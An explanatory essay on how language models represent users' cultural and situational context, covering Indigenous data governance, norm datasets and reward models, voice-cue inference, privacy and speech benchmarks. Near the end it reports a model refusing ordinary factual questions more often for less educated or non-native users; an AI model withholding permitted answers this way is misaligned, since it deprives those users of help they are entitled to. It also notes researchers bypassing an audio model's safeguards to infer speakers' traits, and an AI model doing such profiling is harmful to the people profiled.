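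The argument about grammar is weaker for current language models, which handle Finnish and Turkish well even though both build words this way. The interviews provide better evidence about where data comes from. Quechua researchers complained that companies relied on outdated Bible translations and colonial-era texts. A model trained on more of these texts might still misunderstand a teenager in Cusco. One Quechua linguist also said that when her group contacted Google, the company suggested they work as volunteers. Better data may well be the remedy, but whether anyone produces it depends on who pays for it and who chooses the texts.

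#### Assuming a history

A model that takes colonisation into account could also stereotype people. For *Insidious by Design*, McKenna and Tshuma (2026) gave 112 prompts to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Copilot between September 2025 and February 2026. Most of the prompts asked for a story about a South African character and differed only in the name. Nompilo Tshuma, a character with a Ndebele or Zulu name, lived in a poor area and hoped to repay her family's sacrifices. Schalk, who had an Afrikaner name, was a young man with a plan, a bursary and an engineering society to join.

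The study is small, and McKenna and Tshuma call it exploratory. They interpreted the stories themselves, and only some of the names included surnames. They attribute the pattern to training data that comes mostly from richer countries. A writer who supplies only a name hasn't asked for a poor character. Apartheid left Black South Africans much poorer on average, so the models may reflect a real inequality, but an average doesn't determine the life of one character.

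An instruction to "consider the user's colonial history" carries a serious risk, because a model that applied it too readily might, given an Indian name, bring up the Raj in a reply about a phone bill. The decolonial critique is more useful to developers choosing data, tests and default wording than to a chatbot trying to infer one person's past. In a conversation, history should usually come up because the user has mentioned it or because it is part of the subject, as when somebody asks about the Indian Rebellion of 1857.

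### Consent and ownership

If models need more material from Indigenous languages, somebody has to decide who may collect it and how they may use it. Ordinary research ethics relies mainly on individual consent, but a speaker who agrees to be recorded may have no right to give away a story that belongs to her family or community.

Indigenous organisations have drawn up principles for collective control of data, such as CARE (collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics) and OCAP (ownership, control, access and possession). Pursuit's *AI must be built with Indigenous Knowledges, not against them* explains that under both, communities make the decisions about their own data. Macquarie University's *Relational Futures* (2026), the full report of Carlson and Worrell's project, calls for consent, control and community governance of data in all AI systems.

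Cooper and colleagues interviewed 17 researchers about their work on language technology in or with Aboriginal or Torres Strait Islander communities. All 17 said that a project must start from something the community needs, and that researchers should make the mutual benefits clear at the outset. Some also negotiated who would have access to the data. Based on the interviews and existing principles, Cooper and colleagues recommend that communities own or co-own the results. They also recommend storing recordings in a lasting archive because, as one interviewee put it, "Apps and websites are disposable". Most of the interviewees were not Indigenous, so the study gives only an indirect view of what communities want.

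Hutchinson and colleagues' project on Aboriginal English shows how hard it is to share control when a company pays. Google funds the work and chose its goal of improving speech recognition. The University of Western Australia contributes expertise and established relationships with communities. An Indigenous Advisory Committee guides the project, and an Indigenous-owned company designed the prompts for the recordings. Participants receive payment and can record at home, and the project excludes taboo and potentially harmful material.

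Google will use the recordings, and the partners expect to make them openly available, subject to further advice from the committee. Open access would let other researchers, including Indigenous ones, build tools without asking Google. It would also let companies with no relationship to the speakers use their voices.

*Indigenous Futures in Generative Artificial Intelligence* describes the resulting dilemma. A community that contributes its knowledge to a generative AI system may lose control of that knowledge, but staying out leaves the existing bias in place. Communities can partly avoid this dilemma by running their own projects. Hutchinson and colleagues mention Masakhane, a network of researchers working on African languages, and Papa Reo, a Māori-led project. Such groups can build a speech recogniser or translation tool under their own rules, but they lack the money and computing power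 of a large AI company, and many of their members will keep using that company's chatbot.

A community needs to settle who may train models on its recordings before anyone starts collecting them. A speaker who changes her mind can ask an archive to take down a recording, but once a company has trained a model on it, removing its influence is much harder.

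## How context is represented in a language model, and what is lost

Developers can give a language model context that a transcript leaves out in several ways, and each loses something different. They can train the model on a community's recordings, describe the situation in the prompt, feed in sound or images, look up stored norms, or adjust the model's internal activity while it runs.

### Describing the situation in the prompt

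The simplest method is to describe the situation in text. *SocialMind* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) automates this for people who feel awkward in conversation. The user wears glasses with a camera, microphones and a small display that shows suggestions for what to say next. Software on the glasses locates points on the other person's face and hands, and small classifiers turn these points into labels, which go into a language model's prompt.

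| Field in the prompt | Possible values |
|---|---|
| Social norm (what the speaker is doing) | Greeting, request, apology, persuasion |
| Social relation | Peers, elder and junior, mentor and mentee, student and professor |
| Formality | Formal, informal |
| Location | Office, open area, restaurant, conference break |
| Facial expression | Confusion, neutral, frowning, happiness, sadness, anger |
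| Gesture | Nodding, shaking the head, spreading the hands, thumbs up |
| Personal distance | Proper, too far, too close |

The user can tell the system about the occasion in advance, such as a planned chat with a senior professor during a conference break. Otherwise, the system compares the camera's view with stored pictures of places. The prompt also includes both people's interests, taken from earlier conversations, and the day's weather and news.

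The first four fields allow 4 × 4 × 2 × 4 = 128 social settings. A funeral would have to be recorded as something like a formal conversation in an open area, and a widow's polite smile as "happiness". The labels also mix movements, such as "frowning", with interpretations, such as "confusion", which the language model can't check because it never receives the picture. One rule in the fixed part of the prompt treats a distance of 1.5 to 4 feet as a sign of closeness, although customary distances between people vary by country.

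Yang and colleagues tested SocialMind mostly on conversations between two language models, with GPT-4o as the judge. It scored 61.7% higher than the best alternative for using non-verbal cues, but the alternatives received only the words. The simulation also picked the other speaker's cue at random on each turn, so a confused look could accompany a clear remark. A suggestion could therefore score well for mentioning confusion that made no sense. In a study with 20 people, nearly 70% were satisfied with the suggestions. About 95% were willing to use the glasses, but only around 80% wanted to talk to someone else wearing them.

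Despite these losses, a crude written label can help a model more than a rich signal, as *Hear2Act* found when notes on a customer's reaction more than doubled the success rate.

### Signals, stored norms and vectors

Feeding in sound or images directly avoids the fixed list of labels, so nobody has to decide beforehand that a polite smile might matter. An image encoder works much like an audio encoder, except that it typically divides a picture into small squares and turns each one into a list of numbers. Some detail is lost at this stage, especially in video, where models usually process only a sample of the frames. At three frames per second, the rate SocialMind uses for face tracking, a glance lasting a fifth of a second can fall between two frames. Even when the model receives the cue, the perception–action gap remains.

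In retrieval, software keeps a collection of norms, finds the ones most similar to the user's message, and adds them to the prompt. Developers can correct an entry without retraining the model, but similar wording is a poor guide to whether a norm applies. For example, a norm about modest clothing may be relevant to a request for sunscreen advice but share no words with it.

*NORMCRAFT* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared its own method with retrieval, in which a small model received the three closest matches from 2,016 short texts. On questions from CultureBank, a collection of cultural advice scenarios, the share of replies that mentioned an expected norm fell from 81.3% without retrieval to between 45% and 50% with it. The texts came from only 610 norms across 124 countries and regions, or about five per place, so the right norm was probably often missing. A bigger collection might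 do better, but the result suggests that giving a model irrelevant norms can be worse than giving it none.

A cultural vector bypasses the prompt altogether. As a model processes text, it represents each token as a long list of numbers called a hidden state. A researcher can run the same questions with and without a phrase such as "in Japan", average the hidden states at one layer, and subtract:

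v = mean(h with "in Japan") − mean(h without it).

When the model answers a new question, the researcher adds a multiple of this vector to its hidden states (h′ = h + αv). A larger α pushes the answer further towards whatever the model associates with Japan, including stereotypes, and too large a value can garble the text. Averaging also removes much of what distinguishes one occasion from another, so a fixed vector makes the same adjustment whether the user is at a funeral or a party in Tokyo. The vector is also harder for users to read and correct than a sentence in a prompt, because it is a list of several thousand numbers.

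Training on situated examples changes the model itself, so the knowledge is available in every conversation without taking up space in the context window. But the model may lose other abilities. When Zhang and colleagues trained a small model to write culturally appropriate replies, most of its scores for open-ended advice rose, but its accuracy on multiple-choice social studies questions fell from 94.0% to 83.5%.

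### How researchers build a norm dataset

Both retrieval and training need a supply of norms. For NormBank, Ziems and colleagues took their basic categories from Goffman's comparison of social life to the theatre. They began with 129 settings, such as a bus, an elevator and an amusement park. GPT-3 then completed phrases such as "some roles at a casino:", which produced 928 different roles, and listed behaviours for each, including unexpected ones.

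Crowdworkers in the United States received a setting and a behaviour, and described circumstances in which that behaviour would be expected, okay or unexpected. For example, spitting at a dentist's office is unexpected from the dentist or from a patient who is still checking in. The workers chose conditions from menus that covered factors such as age, noise, weather and country, and they could add their own.

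Earlier datasets usually started with a story and recorded what people ought to do in it. Starting with the behaviour instead made the workers look for facts that would reverse the judgement. This matters because two norms can hold separately but not together. It is usually fine for a waiter to drink soda, or for someone to drink soda while working, but a waiter shouldn't drink soda while working. A database with only the first two rules would give the wrong answer in the third case. Logicians call this kind of reasoning non-monotonic, because a new fact can cancel an earlier conclusion.

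The average norm in NormBank has 2.63 conditions, so it leaves out nearly everything about the occasion, such as who is watching or what happened the day before. A classifier trained on these norms still chose the right label for new combinations of setting and behaviour 75.4% of the time. Training on NormBank first raised a model's accuracy at choosing between two actions on moral grounds from 64.3% to 71.1%, but accuracy rose by only 0.4 points on a test based on people's real-life anecdotes.

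### CRISP: rewarding replies that fit the situation

Stored norms are general, but users ask about particular situations. In *CRISP*, Yuan, Ye and colleagues (2026) trained a model to judge whether a reply fits the situation at hand. They gathered 1,629 norms from three existing datasets and had GPT-5.5 place each one in up to three "chronotopes", which are short outlines of a scene's time, place, occasion, relationships and formality. A norm about opening presents, for example, might be placed in an office farewell, a child's birthday party and a first dinner with future in-laws. The term comes from the literary theorist Mikhail Bakhtin, who used it for the way a novel ties time and place together.

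GPT-5.5 turned each outline into a scenario in which somebody has to decide what to do, without stating the norm. The same model then checked the scenario in several roles. In one, it answered the question without being given the norm. In another, it judged whether the answer was appropriate, whether the answer identified the norm from evidence in the scene, and whether the scenario gave the norm away. The researchers discarded any scenario that still failed after five rounds of checking, which left 4,430 scenarios from 19 cultural groups.

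This process produces clear scenarios, but it keeps a scenario only if GPT-5.5 can infer the norm. It is therefore likely to clarify or remove scenes with the faint or ambiguous cues that confuse people in real life.

#### Learning to score a reply

Yuan and colleagues collected replies from ten language models, added others of deliberately varied quality, and had GPT-5.6 Sol grade them from 1 to 5 with the norm in view. They then trained a reward model, which gives each reply a single score, on pairs of replies to the same scenario. If r(x, y) is the score for reply y in scenario x, the reward model's estimate of the probability that reply A is better than reply B is

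P(A beats B) = σ( r(x, A) − r(x, B) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

For example, a lead of two points gives a probability of about 88%. Training adjusts the scores so that replies with higher grades get higher probabilities.

One use of the reward model is to choose the best of 16 replies. On NormCompass, a test of 222 scenarios from the same process, this raised the average grade from 3.60, for a random choice, to 3.92. On CultureForest, a separate test, this raised the score from 56.9 to 60.2. Seven general-purpose reward models did worse than a random choice on CultureForest.

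General reward models may mistake politeness for fitting behaviour. In a scenario about a farewell present at a German workplace, the fitting response is to open it in front of the group, but the general models preferred a reply that recommended thanking everyone warmly and opening it later in private.

#### Training with the scores

The reward model can also train another language model. The language model writes several replies to a scenario, and the training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization, makes those with above-average scores more likely. Yuan and colleagues added a second reward for identifying the right norm:

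total reward = cultural score + λ × P(grounded).

P(grounded) is a separate model's estimate of the probability that the reply and its stated reason are based on the relevant norm. The weight λ worked well at 0.1 or 0.2.

| Training | Qwen3-4B, NormCompass | Qwen3-4B, CultureForest | Qwen3-8B, NormCompass | Qwen3-8B, CultureForest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.27 | 56.2 | 3.71 | 60.1 |
| General reward model | 3.52 | 24.0 | 3.60 | 29.4 |
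| CRISP | 3.69 | 57.6 | 3.95 | 60.1 |
| CRISP with norm reward | 3.86 | 60.3 | 4.01 | 58.8 |

The gains on NormCompass are clear, but that test favours CRISP because GPT-5.6 Sol both supplied the training grades and marked the answers. Two people who graded 100 replies agreed with GPT-5.6 Sol about as well as they agreed with each other. On CultureForest, the smaller Qwen model improved by up to four points, and a weaker third model gained almost 14. The larger Qwen model dropped slightly, which Yuan and colleagues attribute mainly to badly formatted answers. Bad formatting may also explain part of the collapse under the general reward model.

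Training with the cultural score alone made replies worse in scenarios where the original model had already identified the norm clearly. The reward model scores only the recommended action, not the reasoning, so it can't reward a model for keeping a correct interpretation. Adding the norm reward reduced this decline.

### NORMCRAFT: writing the norm down first

NORMCRAFT, from November 2026, divides the work between two language models. A norm generator G receives the user's message x and writes down the norms that apply. A second model, the responder R, receives both the message and the norms:

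n = G(x), then y = R(x, n).

Zhang and colleagues trained only the generator. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 turn each norm into three kinds of scene. If the norm is that guests take off their shoes, one scene might show a guest who is about to arrive, another a guest who has left her shoes by the door, and the third a guest who walks in wearing boots. The correct output for all three is the same norm, so the generator has to learn to distinguish what someone did from what people expected. The training set contained 1,290 examples.

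Two measures summarise the results. Coverage is the share of replies that contain at least one norm from the reference answer. Faithfulness is the share of a reply's claims about norms that match the reference answer, averaged across all replies. If a reply makes four claims about norms and one matches, it counts fully towards coverage but scores 25% for faithfulness.

In the table, the responder is always Qwen3.5-4B, and any generator is Qwen3.5-9B. SafeWorld is a set of 483 questions with cultural or legal norms as reference answers.

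| Method | SafeWorld coverage | SafeWorld faithfulness | CultureBank coverage | CultureBank faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responder alone | 52.4% | 31.7% | 81.3% | 17.2% |
| Responder reasons first | 57.6% | 37.7% | 77.1% | 19.7% |
| Responder trained on example replies | 58.8% | 39.1% | 78.7% | 34.9% |
| Untrained generator | 72.7% | 43.4% | 67.7% | 18.6% |
| Untrained generator with three examples | 74.1% | 49.3% | 74.9% | 23.7% |
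| NORMCRAFT | 76.8% | 53.2% | 81.6% | 28.1% |

Most of the improvement in SafeWorld coverage came from prompting for the norms in a separate step, and didn't require training the generator. An untrained generator the same size as the responder raised coverage to 75.4%, so the generator's larger size doesn't explain this gain. General reasoning helped much less. The small model could evidently state many of the norms but didn't unless prompted for them.

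The case for training the generator is weaker. Two people scored replies to 50 SafeWorld scenarios without knowing which system had written each reply. They found coverage of 73% for NORMCRAFT and 75% for the untrained generator with three examples, a difference well within the margin of error, compared with 51% for the responder alone. Claude Opus 5.5, used as the generator without special training, reached 84.3% on the full set by the automatic measure, although its guidance led to slightly lower faithfulness than NORMCRAFT's.

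The trained generator also helped all 14 responders that Zhang and colleagues tried on SafeWorld, with smaller gains for the larger Qwen models. But if the generator supplies a wrong norm, the responder may repeat it. The generator also doesn't estimate its confidence and has no explicit way to settle conflicts between norms. Zhang and colleagues recommend that applications let users see and dispute the norms, which is possible because they are in plain text.

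### Five general difficulties

#### People rarely write down what everyone present knows

*There is no Artificial General Intelligence* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2019) reports that the linguist Jef Verschueren tried to spell out everything implicit in the question "Go anywhere today?" and still hadn't finished after 15 lines. If training text leaves out what is obvious to people, we would expect models to lack that information.

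The everyday-norms study found that models predict American norms very accurately, so they must learn much of this unwritten knowledge indirectly. Etiquette columns, novels and complaints about neighbours all reveal what people expect. Coverage is thinner where fewer people could publish, and colonial archives often lack accounts by colonised people. Training text supplies almost none of the facts of a particular conversation, such as whether the user's mother has just walked into the room.

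#### Countries stand in for cultures

NormBank uses the country where a scene takes place as a proxy for regional culture. CRISP's statistics count Hong Kong under China, Zulu and Batswana norms under South Africa, and African American norms under the United States. Yuan and colleagues kept the original labels in the data, but the published totals don't show how many scenarios concern Hong Kong.

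A country name is still better than nothing, since norms differ between countries. It works best as a starting assumption that the user can easily correct. A dataset should also distinguish the country where an event takes place from the country where many of its customs come from. For a Vietnamese family's dinner in Berlin, these are Germany and Vietnam. NormBank can record ethnicity and religion separately from the country, so its format could describe this dinner. But its annotators all lived in the United States, and few of them would have known the dinner's norms.

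#### Annotators disagree for good reasons

People with different backgrounds may describe the same norm differently and still be correct. Ziems and colleagues therefore published NormBank with its annotators' answers to surveys on politics and moral values, so that later researchers can look for patterns in the disagreements.

A single reward score can't preserve differences in what people prefer. Suppose 60% of people in a community prefer reply A and 40% prefer reply B. With the formula CRISP uses, the best-fitting scores put A ahead by ln(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.41 points. A system that always picks the highest-scoring reply will then choose A every time, so the 40% never get the reply they prefer. In CRISP itself, one language model assigns all the training grades, so human disagreement never enters them.

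Some disagreement is error, though. Evaluators found that only 82.5% of the situations in a sample from NormBank were sensible, meaning that all their conditions could be true at once. A dataset that kept every dissenting answer would keep those mistakes too. Researchers need to know why annotators disagree, which takes more work than counting votes.

#### Norms change after training

In early 2020, handshakes went from expected to unwelcome in much of the world within weeks. A model trained on text from 2019 would still have recommended them. NormBank's annotators worked in 2022, and Ziems and colleagues say they have no data on how quickly its entries become unreliable.

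Norms clearly change, but it is uncertain how quickly a model's knowledge of them goes out of date. The rate must also vary, since rules about funerals probably last longer than rules about phones at dinner. How easily developers can update a norm depends on the method. They can edit a prompt or a stored norm in minutes, whereas a norm learned in training may persist until the model's next version. A separate generator like NORMCRAFT's falls in between, because developers can retrain it without changing the model that talks to the user.

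#### Context has no natural boundary

Landgrebe and Smith compare context to a horizon with no sharp edge. It includes facts and also possibilities, such as that the other person is lying or that a husband may come home at any moment. NormBank shows how quickly a list of possible contexts becomes unmanageable. Its scheme has 404 conditions for the environment and 578 for people's attributes, which gives about 157 million ways to choose three. Many of these combinations are impossible, but the rest are still far too many for annotators to check.

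It is therefore impossible to list every context in advance, and a model has to judge what is relevant. People do this without a complete list, so the task is possible without one. The NORMCRAFT results suggest that models can do it to a useful degree, but that their success depends heavily on how the question directs them. Their judgement can also fail, as it did when loosely related norms added through retrieval made the replies worse.

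### Landgrebe and Smith's impossibility argument

Landgrebe and Smith drew a much stronger conclusion in 2019. Their argument has four steps:

1. There can be no mathematical model of the behaviour that occurs in human dialogue.
2. Therefore, no computer program can implement such a model.
3. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) requires the ability to emulate human dialogue.
4. Therefore, there can be no AGI.

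The argument depends mainly on its first step, for which Landgrebe and Smith give three reasons: dialogue doesn't meet the conditions of any known type of mathematical model, it varies too much for any training set to cover, and the words alone don't contain what a listener needs to interpret them.

#### The conditions for a mathematical model

Many models of processes over time assume the Markov property, under which the next step depends only on the present state. Conversation lacks this property. In Landgrebe and Smith's example, Mary says something in round seven that refers back to round three. Her remark reminds Jack of an experience she knows nothing about, and his answer surprises her. They call such an answer "erratic" and compare it to the decay of a radioactive atom.

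Later language models have undermined this premise. They estimate the probability of each token from all the earlier tokens in the context window,

P(w₁, …, wₙ) = Π P(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁),

so a remark in round three can affect the reply in round seven directly. Landgrebe and Smith knew of an early model of this kind, GPT-2, but dismissed it partly because it had answered only 4.1% of the questions in one test correctly. That turned out to be a poor guide to what larger models could do.

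The comparison with radioactive decay also weakens their argument, because physicists model the probabilities of decay extremely well even though nobody can predict when a single atom will decay. Similarly, a chatbot only needs to respond sensibly to Jack's surprising answer once he has given it, without having predicted it, and Mary can do no more than that.

#### Unlimited variety

Language models don't need to have met each situation in training. Current chatbots regularly give coherent answers to combinations of topics that nobody has written about, and training on CRISP's scenarios improved two of three models on a test from another source. These results weaken Landgrebe and Smith's argument that there could never be enough examples to train on because human conversation is as varied as human culture. Their argument is still partly right about rare situations and societies with little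 published text, where models make many mistakes.

Landgrebe and Smith also held that reinforcement learning could not produce convincing dialogue, because a machine cannot score a conversation as it can a game of Go. But CRISP's reward model assigns such scores, and companies have trained chatbots with scores learned from human preferences since the early 2020s. Landgrebe and Smith were right that a good score is hard to define. In Yuan and colleagues' experiments, training on a general-purpose score cut two models' results on CultureForest by about half.

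#### Life experience

According to Landgrebe and Smith, a machine lacks the intentions, body and personal history that people draw on in conversation, so most people would quickly notice that something was wrong. In 2025, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen tested whether people notice by having participants exchange text messages with a person and a machine for five minutes and then decide which was which. When GPT-4.5 was instructed to play a particular character, participants took it for the human 73% of the time.

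This result undermines the prediction, at least for short written chats, but it doesn't show that GPT-4.5 has intentions. Landgrebe and Smith also set a higher standard, which requires the machine to hold a spoken conversation of any length, see the other person and respond to their gestures and expressions. The tests of voice and vision suggest that current systems fall well short of this standard, but they don't show that meeting it is mathematically impossible.

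#### What the words leave out

The third and strongest reason is that if two people in different situations send exactly the same message, a program that receives only the message has no basis for treating them differently. Even a very large model, given only the earlier question about what happens to a body after death, can at best estimate whether a student or a bereaved relative is more likely to have sent it.

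This mathematical limit is real, but it comes from the input and would apply equally to a person reading the message. Landgrebe and Smith themselves note that many people find it hard to talk on the phone to someone they have never met, because the two don't share a physical setting. But a caller can describe the room or answer questions about it, and a chatbot's user can do the same.

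## When a model should ask, infer or leave a cue alone

A model that lacks a fact about its user's situation can ask for it, infer it from a cue, or write a reply that works without it. To choose between these, a developer has three questions to answer about any cue:

1. Can the model detect it reliably in this setting?
2. Is it relevant, so that it would change the best reply to this request?
3. Is the model entitled to use it for this purpose?

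A cue can pass the first two questions and fail the third. Suppose a woman phones an insurer's voice agent for a life insurance quote and wheezes as she speaks. A good audio model could hear the wheeze, which is relevant to the price because people with lung disease tend to die younger. But she has answered the insurer's health questions and expects a quote based on her answers. She hasn't agreed to have her health assessed from her voice, and she can't dispute a diagnosis that nobody has told her about. An insurer that suspects applicants of lying can openly ask them to see a doctor.

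If the same woman began to gasp for breath, the agent should ask whether she needs an ambulance. Whether a model is entitled to use a cue therefore depends on both the cue and what the model does with it.

One way to enforce such limits is to withhold the audio from the model. *The Model Hears You* (2025) argues that companies using audio models should consider the principle of least privilege, a computer security rule that gives each part of a system only the access its job requires. In its experiments, GPT-4o could infer a speaker's identity, gender and emotional state with some success once the researchers had bypassed its safeguards. Under this principle, a telephone line that only reads out account balances should give its model only a transcript. The same design would suit an emergency line badly, because a transcript leaves out sobbing and a second voice.

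### How often a signal is right

A detector that is usually right can still give signals that are usually wrong. Suppose that 2% of callers to a general helpline are children, and that a voice detector is right 95% of the time for children and adults alike. Among 10,000 callers there are 200 children, and the detector flags 190 of them. It also flags 5% of the 9,800 adults, which is 490 people. Only 190 of the 680 flagged callers are children:

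P(child | signal) = (0.95 × 0.02) / (0.95 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.98) ≈ 0.28.

A "child" signal on this helpline is correct only about 28% of the time. The figures are illustrative, and 95% accuracy is a generous assumption. In VoxSafeBench, Wang and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro whether a speaker was a child or an adult, and it was right 83% of the time. If that rate held for both groups, a "child" signal on this helpline would be correct about 9% of the time.

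The reliability of a signal depends on the setting, as with a scowl at a complaints desk. On a school's homework helper where 60% of users are children, the 95% detector would be right 97% of the time when it flagged a user as a child. The absence of a flag is also informative on the helpline, because only about one unflagged caller in 930 is a child.

Further evidence helps if it is independent. The signal multiplies the odds that the caller is a child by 0.95 / 0.05 = 19, from 1:49 to 19:49. If the caller also mentions homework, and children do so ten times as often as adults, the odds rise to 190:49, a probability of about 80%. Running the detector again on the next sentence adds much less, because if a woman's high voice caused a false detection the first time, it will probably do so again.

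### What each mistake costs

Whether a 28% chance of a child should change the reply depends on how bad each mistake would be. Take a caller who wants to know how to use a power drill, and give each outcome a cost in arbitrary units:

| Response | Cost if the caller is a child | Cost if the caller is an adult |
|---|---|---|
| Answer plainly | 100 | 0 |
| Answer with a caution | 40 | 1 |
| Ask whether an adult will do the drilling | 10 | 4 |
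| Decline and suggest finding an adult | 2 | 20 |

Asking has a cost even with a child, because some children will say whatever gets them the instructions. Weighting each cost by the chance of that kind of caller, as in the earlier sum for expected harm, gives each response an expected cost. The response with the lowest expected cost differs in each of four situations:

| Situation | Chance of a child | Answer | Caution | Ask | Decline | Best response |
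|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpline, detector gives no signal | 0.1% | 0.1 | 1.0 | 4.0 | 20.0 | Answer |
| Helpline, no detector | 2% | 2.0 | 1.8 | 4.1 | 19.6 | Caution |
| Helpline, "child" signal | 28% | 27.9 | 11.9 | 5.7 | 15.0 | Ask |
| Homework helper, "child" signal | 97% | 96.6 | 38.7 | 9.8 | 2.6 | Decline |

The loss from each response depends on the request, even if the chance that the caller is a child stays at 28%. If the caller wants to know where the sun goes at night, a plain answer is unlikely to hurt anyone, so the model should give one in simple words. If the caller wants to stop heavy bleeding, asking about age delays help that is urgent at any age. If the caller orders two bottles of wine, asking is unreliable because a child can lie. Suppose asking then leads to a loss of 60 units with a child and 4 with an adult, while passing the order to someone who checks identity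 leads to no loss with a child and a loss of 10 with an adult. The expected loss is 19.68 units for asking and 7.2 for passing the order on.

A developer has to decide how serious each kind of mistake is, and that decision determines which users the mistakes affect. If the helpline declined every drill question after a "child" signal, it would turn away 490 adults for every 190 children. Many of those adults would probably have high or unusual voices, so the system would refuse them again when they next called.

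### Contextual integrity

In a 2004 article, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum argued that privacy depends on whether information flows appropriately, an influential account she called contextual integrity. People tell doctors, friends and employers different things, and each of these contexts has norms about where the information may go next. A person can lose privacy when someone breaks those norms, even if nobody reveals a secret.

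In her 2010 book *Privacy in Context*, Nissenbaum describes a flow of information by its subject, its sender, its recipient, the type of information, and the terms on which it passes, such as in confidence. She counts a new practice as a violation at first sight if it departs from the context's norms on any of these points. The practice may still be justified if it serves the context's values and purposes better than the old one did.

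Suppose the clinic's message in the earlier example of the shared living room contains a test result, and the patient's flatmate has a guest.

| | In the consulting room | Read aloud in the living room |
|---|---|---|
| Whom it concerns | The patient | The patient |
| Sender | Her doctor | The voice assistant, passing on the clinic's message |
| Recipient | The patient | The patient, her flatmate and his guest |
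| Kind of information | A test result | A test result |
| Terms | In confidence | The guest has promised nothing |

The same fact has reached people whom medical norms would exclude. The assistant should therefore offer another way to read the message, for example by saying, "You have a new message. I can show it on your phone." Naming the clinic or announcing that the message is too private to read out would itself reveal something.

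The assistant also shouldn't treat every other voice in the room as a breach of privacy. The patient may have invited her sister so they could hear the result together. If the patient says "Go ahead, read it", the assistant can normally take that as permission to read the result aloud in front of her sister.

Critics often object that contextual integrity favours existing norms, some of which are unjust. In some households, for example, a husband expects to hear all his wife's medical news. Nissenbaum's second step gives a reason to reject that norm, because patients who can't count on confidentiality tell their doctors less. But an assistant has about a second to reply and can't investigate the household, so its developer has to settle such cases beforehand. A cautious default is to send medical messages to a private screen.

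### One user's secret and another user's question

One person may also tell a shared assistant a secret that someone else later asks about. *VoxPrivacy* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested nine speech models on this problem with 7,107 spoken items in English and Chinese. In each dialogue, one speaker discloses something, and either the same speaker or another later asks about it.

The test has three levels. At the first, the speaker tells the model not to share the information with anyone, and the model has to refuse every later request for it. At the second, the speaker says something like "Let's keep this between us", and the model should tell only that speaker. At the third, the speaker gives no instruction but mentions, for example, a worry about medical results, and the model has to infer that the matter is private. Guessing would give 50% accuracy on the last two levels. The table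 shows accuracy in English.

| System | Tell nobody | Tell only the owner | Recognise a secret and tell only the owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 81.4% | 76.1% | 66.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 79.9% | 66.1% | 55.5% |
| Kimi-Audio | 73.0% | 49.6% | 50.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 41.4% | 48.3% | 50.2% |
| Kimi-Audio after special training | 88.1% | 83.9% | 77.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, text with speaker labels | 97.3% | 88.4% | 85.2% |

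The open models could follow a conversation between two people. When the first speaker stated a harmless fact and the second asked about it, the models in the table answered correctly at least about 90% of the time. They failed when the right answer depended on whose voice it was. A smaller set of recordings by 18 volunteers showed much the same pattern as the synthetic speech.

In the paper's third-level results, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 55.5% from the sound and 85.2% from a text that labelled the speakers, so it could usually recognise a secret when told who was talking. Linking a voice to a rule therefore seems to be a larger problem than common sense about what is private, though common sense explains part of the drop between the second and third levels. The paper instead concludes that common sense is the main barrier, more than voice processing.

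Training on about 4,000 hours of such dialogues, mixed with ordinary speech tasks, helped Kimi-Audio a great deal. The model still made the wrong decision about one time in six on the second level, and its accuracy there fell to 77.5% when the other speaker had a similar voice, as siblings often do.

Wang and colleagues reject an external permission system because it would either require everyone to register a voice or separate each person's history from the others'. That objection is fair for shopping lists and kitchen timers, but most people would want a diagnosis kept from other users, and a code on the owner's phone would protect it better than a model that errs this often. Recognising voices also raises the question of entitlement again, because the assistant has to analyse every guest's voice to know that it isn't the owner's.

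### What a voice gives away

A voice model can learn things about speakers that they haven't disclosed. *HearSay Benchmark* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 13 models would infer eight traits from recordings: age, gender, accent, weight, health, education, income and social class. Most of the 22,064 clips came from videos of public lectures. The researchers took the correct answers from the speakers' biographies and public records, and discarded any that were only inferences.

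The nine open models identified gender correctly 92.9% of the time on average and almost never refused. This is unsurprising, since people identify gender too. The results for social traits are more troubling, but they vary much more between models. Qwen3-Omni-Flash was right about income 61.2% of the time and education 58.3%, whereas the open models averaged 25.9% and 14.5%, partly because some of them declined to answer. The paper's claim that such models effectively profile social traits holds for a few of them.

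GPT-4o-Audio refused the most often, including every question about weight and 94.2% of those about income. Gemini 2.5 Pro refused 46.3% of questions about income but only 1.2% of those about gender. When the researchers told six models not to infer personal attributes, the average refusal rate for income rose from 27.8% to 99.9%, and for education from 5.2% to 58.0%. For gender it stayed at 0.9%.

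It is less certain that the models relied on the voice alone. When the researchers gave them transcripts as a check, accuracy fell below chance. But a model may decline to estimate income from a transcript, so the words may still have helped. The models might also have inferred a speaker's income from the quality of the lecture hall's microphone. Neither possibility would reassure a user much, since a call to a voice agent also carries words and room noise.

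VoxSafeBench repeated part of the test with newer models. Gemini 3 Flash identified the income group correctly in 51.7% of cases, compared with 33.3% for guessing. Qwen3-Omni refused 0.26% of the questions about sensitive traits, and GPT-4o-Audio refused 44.7%. An income guess that is wrong almost half the time fails the detection question, whether or not the model is entitled to make it. Sales software might use the guess anyway, because a guess slightly better than chance can be profitable over many calls.

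### Different replies for different people

HearSay asks models about a trait directly, but a user is more likely to encounter the problem in an ordinary reply that changes because of who they seem to be. In the newest evidence, from VoxSafeBench, models mostly preferred one of two candidates who differed only in how their voices sounded.

Text alone can have a similar effect. In January 2026, Elinor Poole-Dayan, Deb Roy and Jad Kabbara presented *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, a study in which they put a short biography of the user before factual questions. Claude 3 Opus refused nearly 11% of the questions when the biography described a less educated person who wasn't a native English speaker, and 3.6% when there was no biography. It declined some questions about subjects such as nuclear power and anatomy for less educated users from Iran or Russia,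 but answered the same questions correctly for other users.

In 2025, Abinitha Gourabathina and colleagues altered patients' messages, for instance by adding typing errors, extra spaces or exclamations, but kept the medical facts the same. The four models they tested became 7% to 9% more likely to advise patients to manage the problem at home. People who type badly because they are old, ill or writing in a second language might therefore get worse advice.

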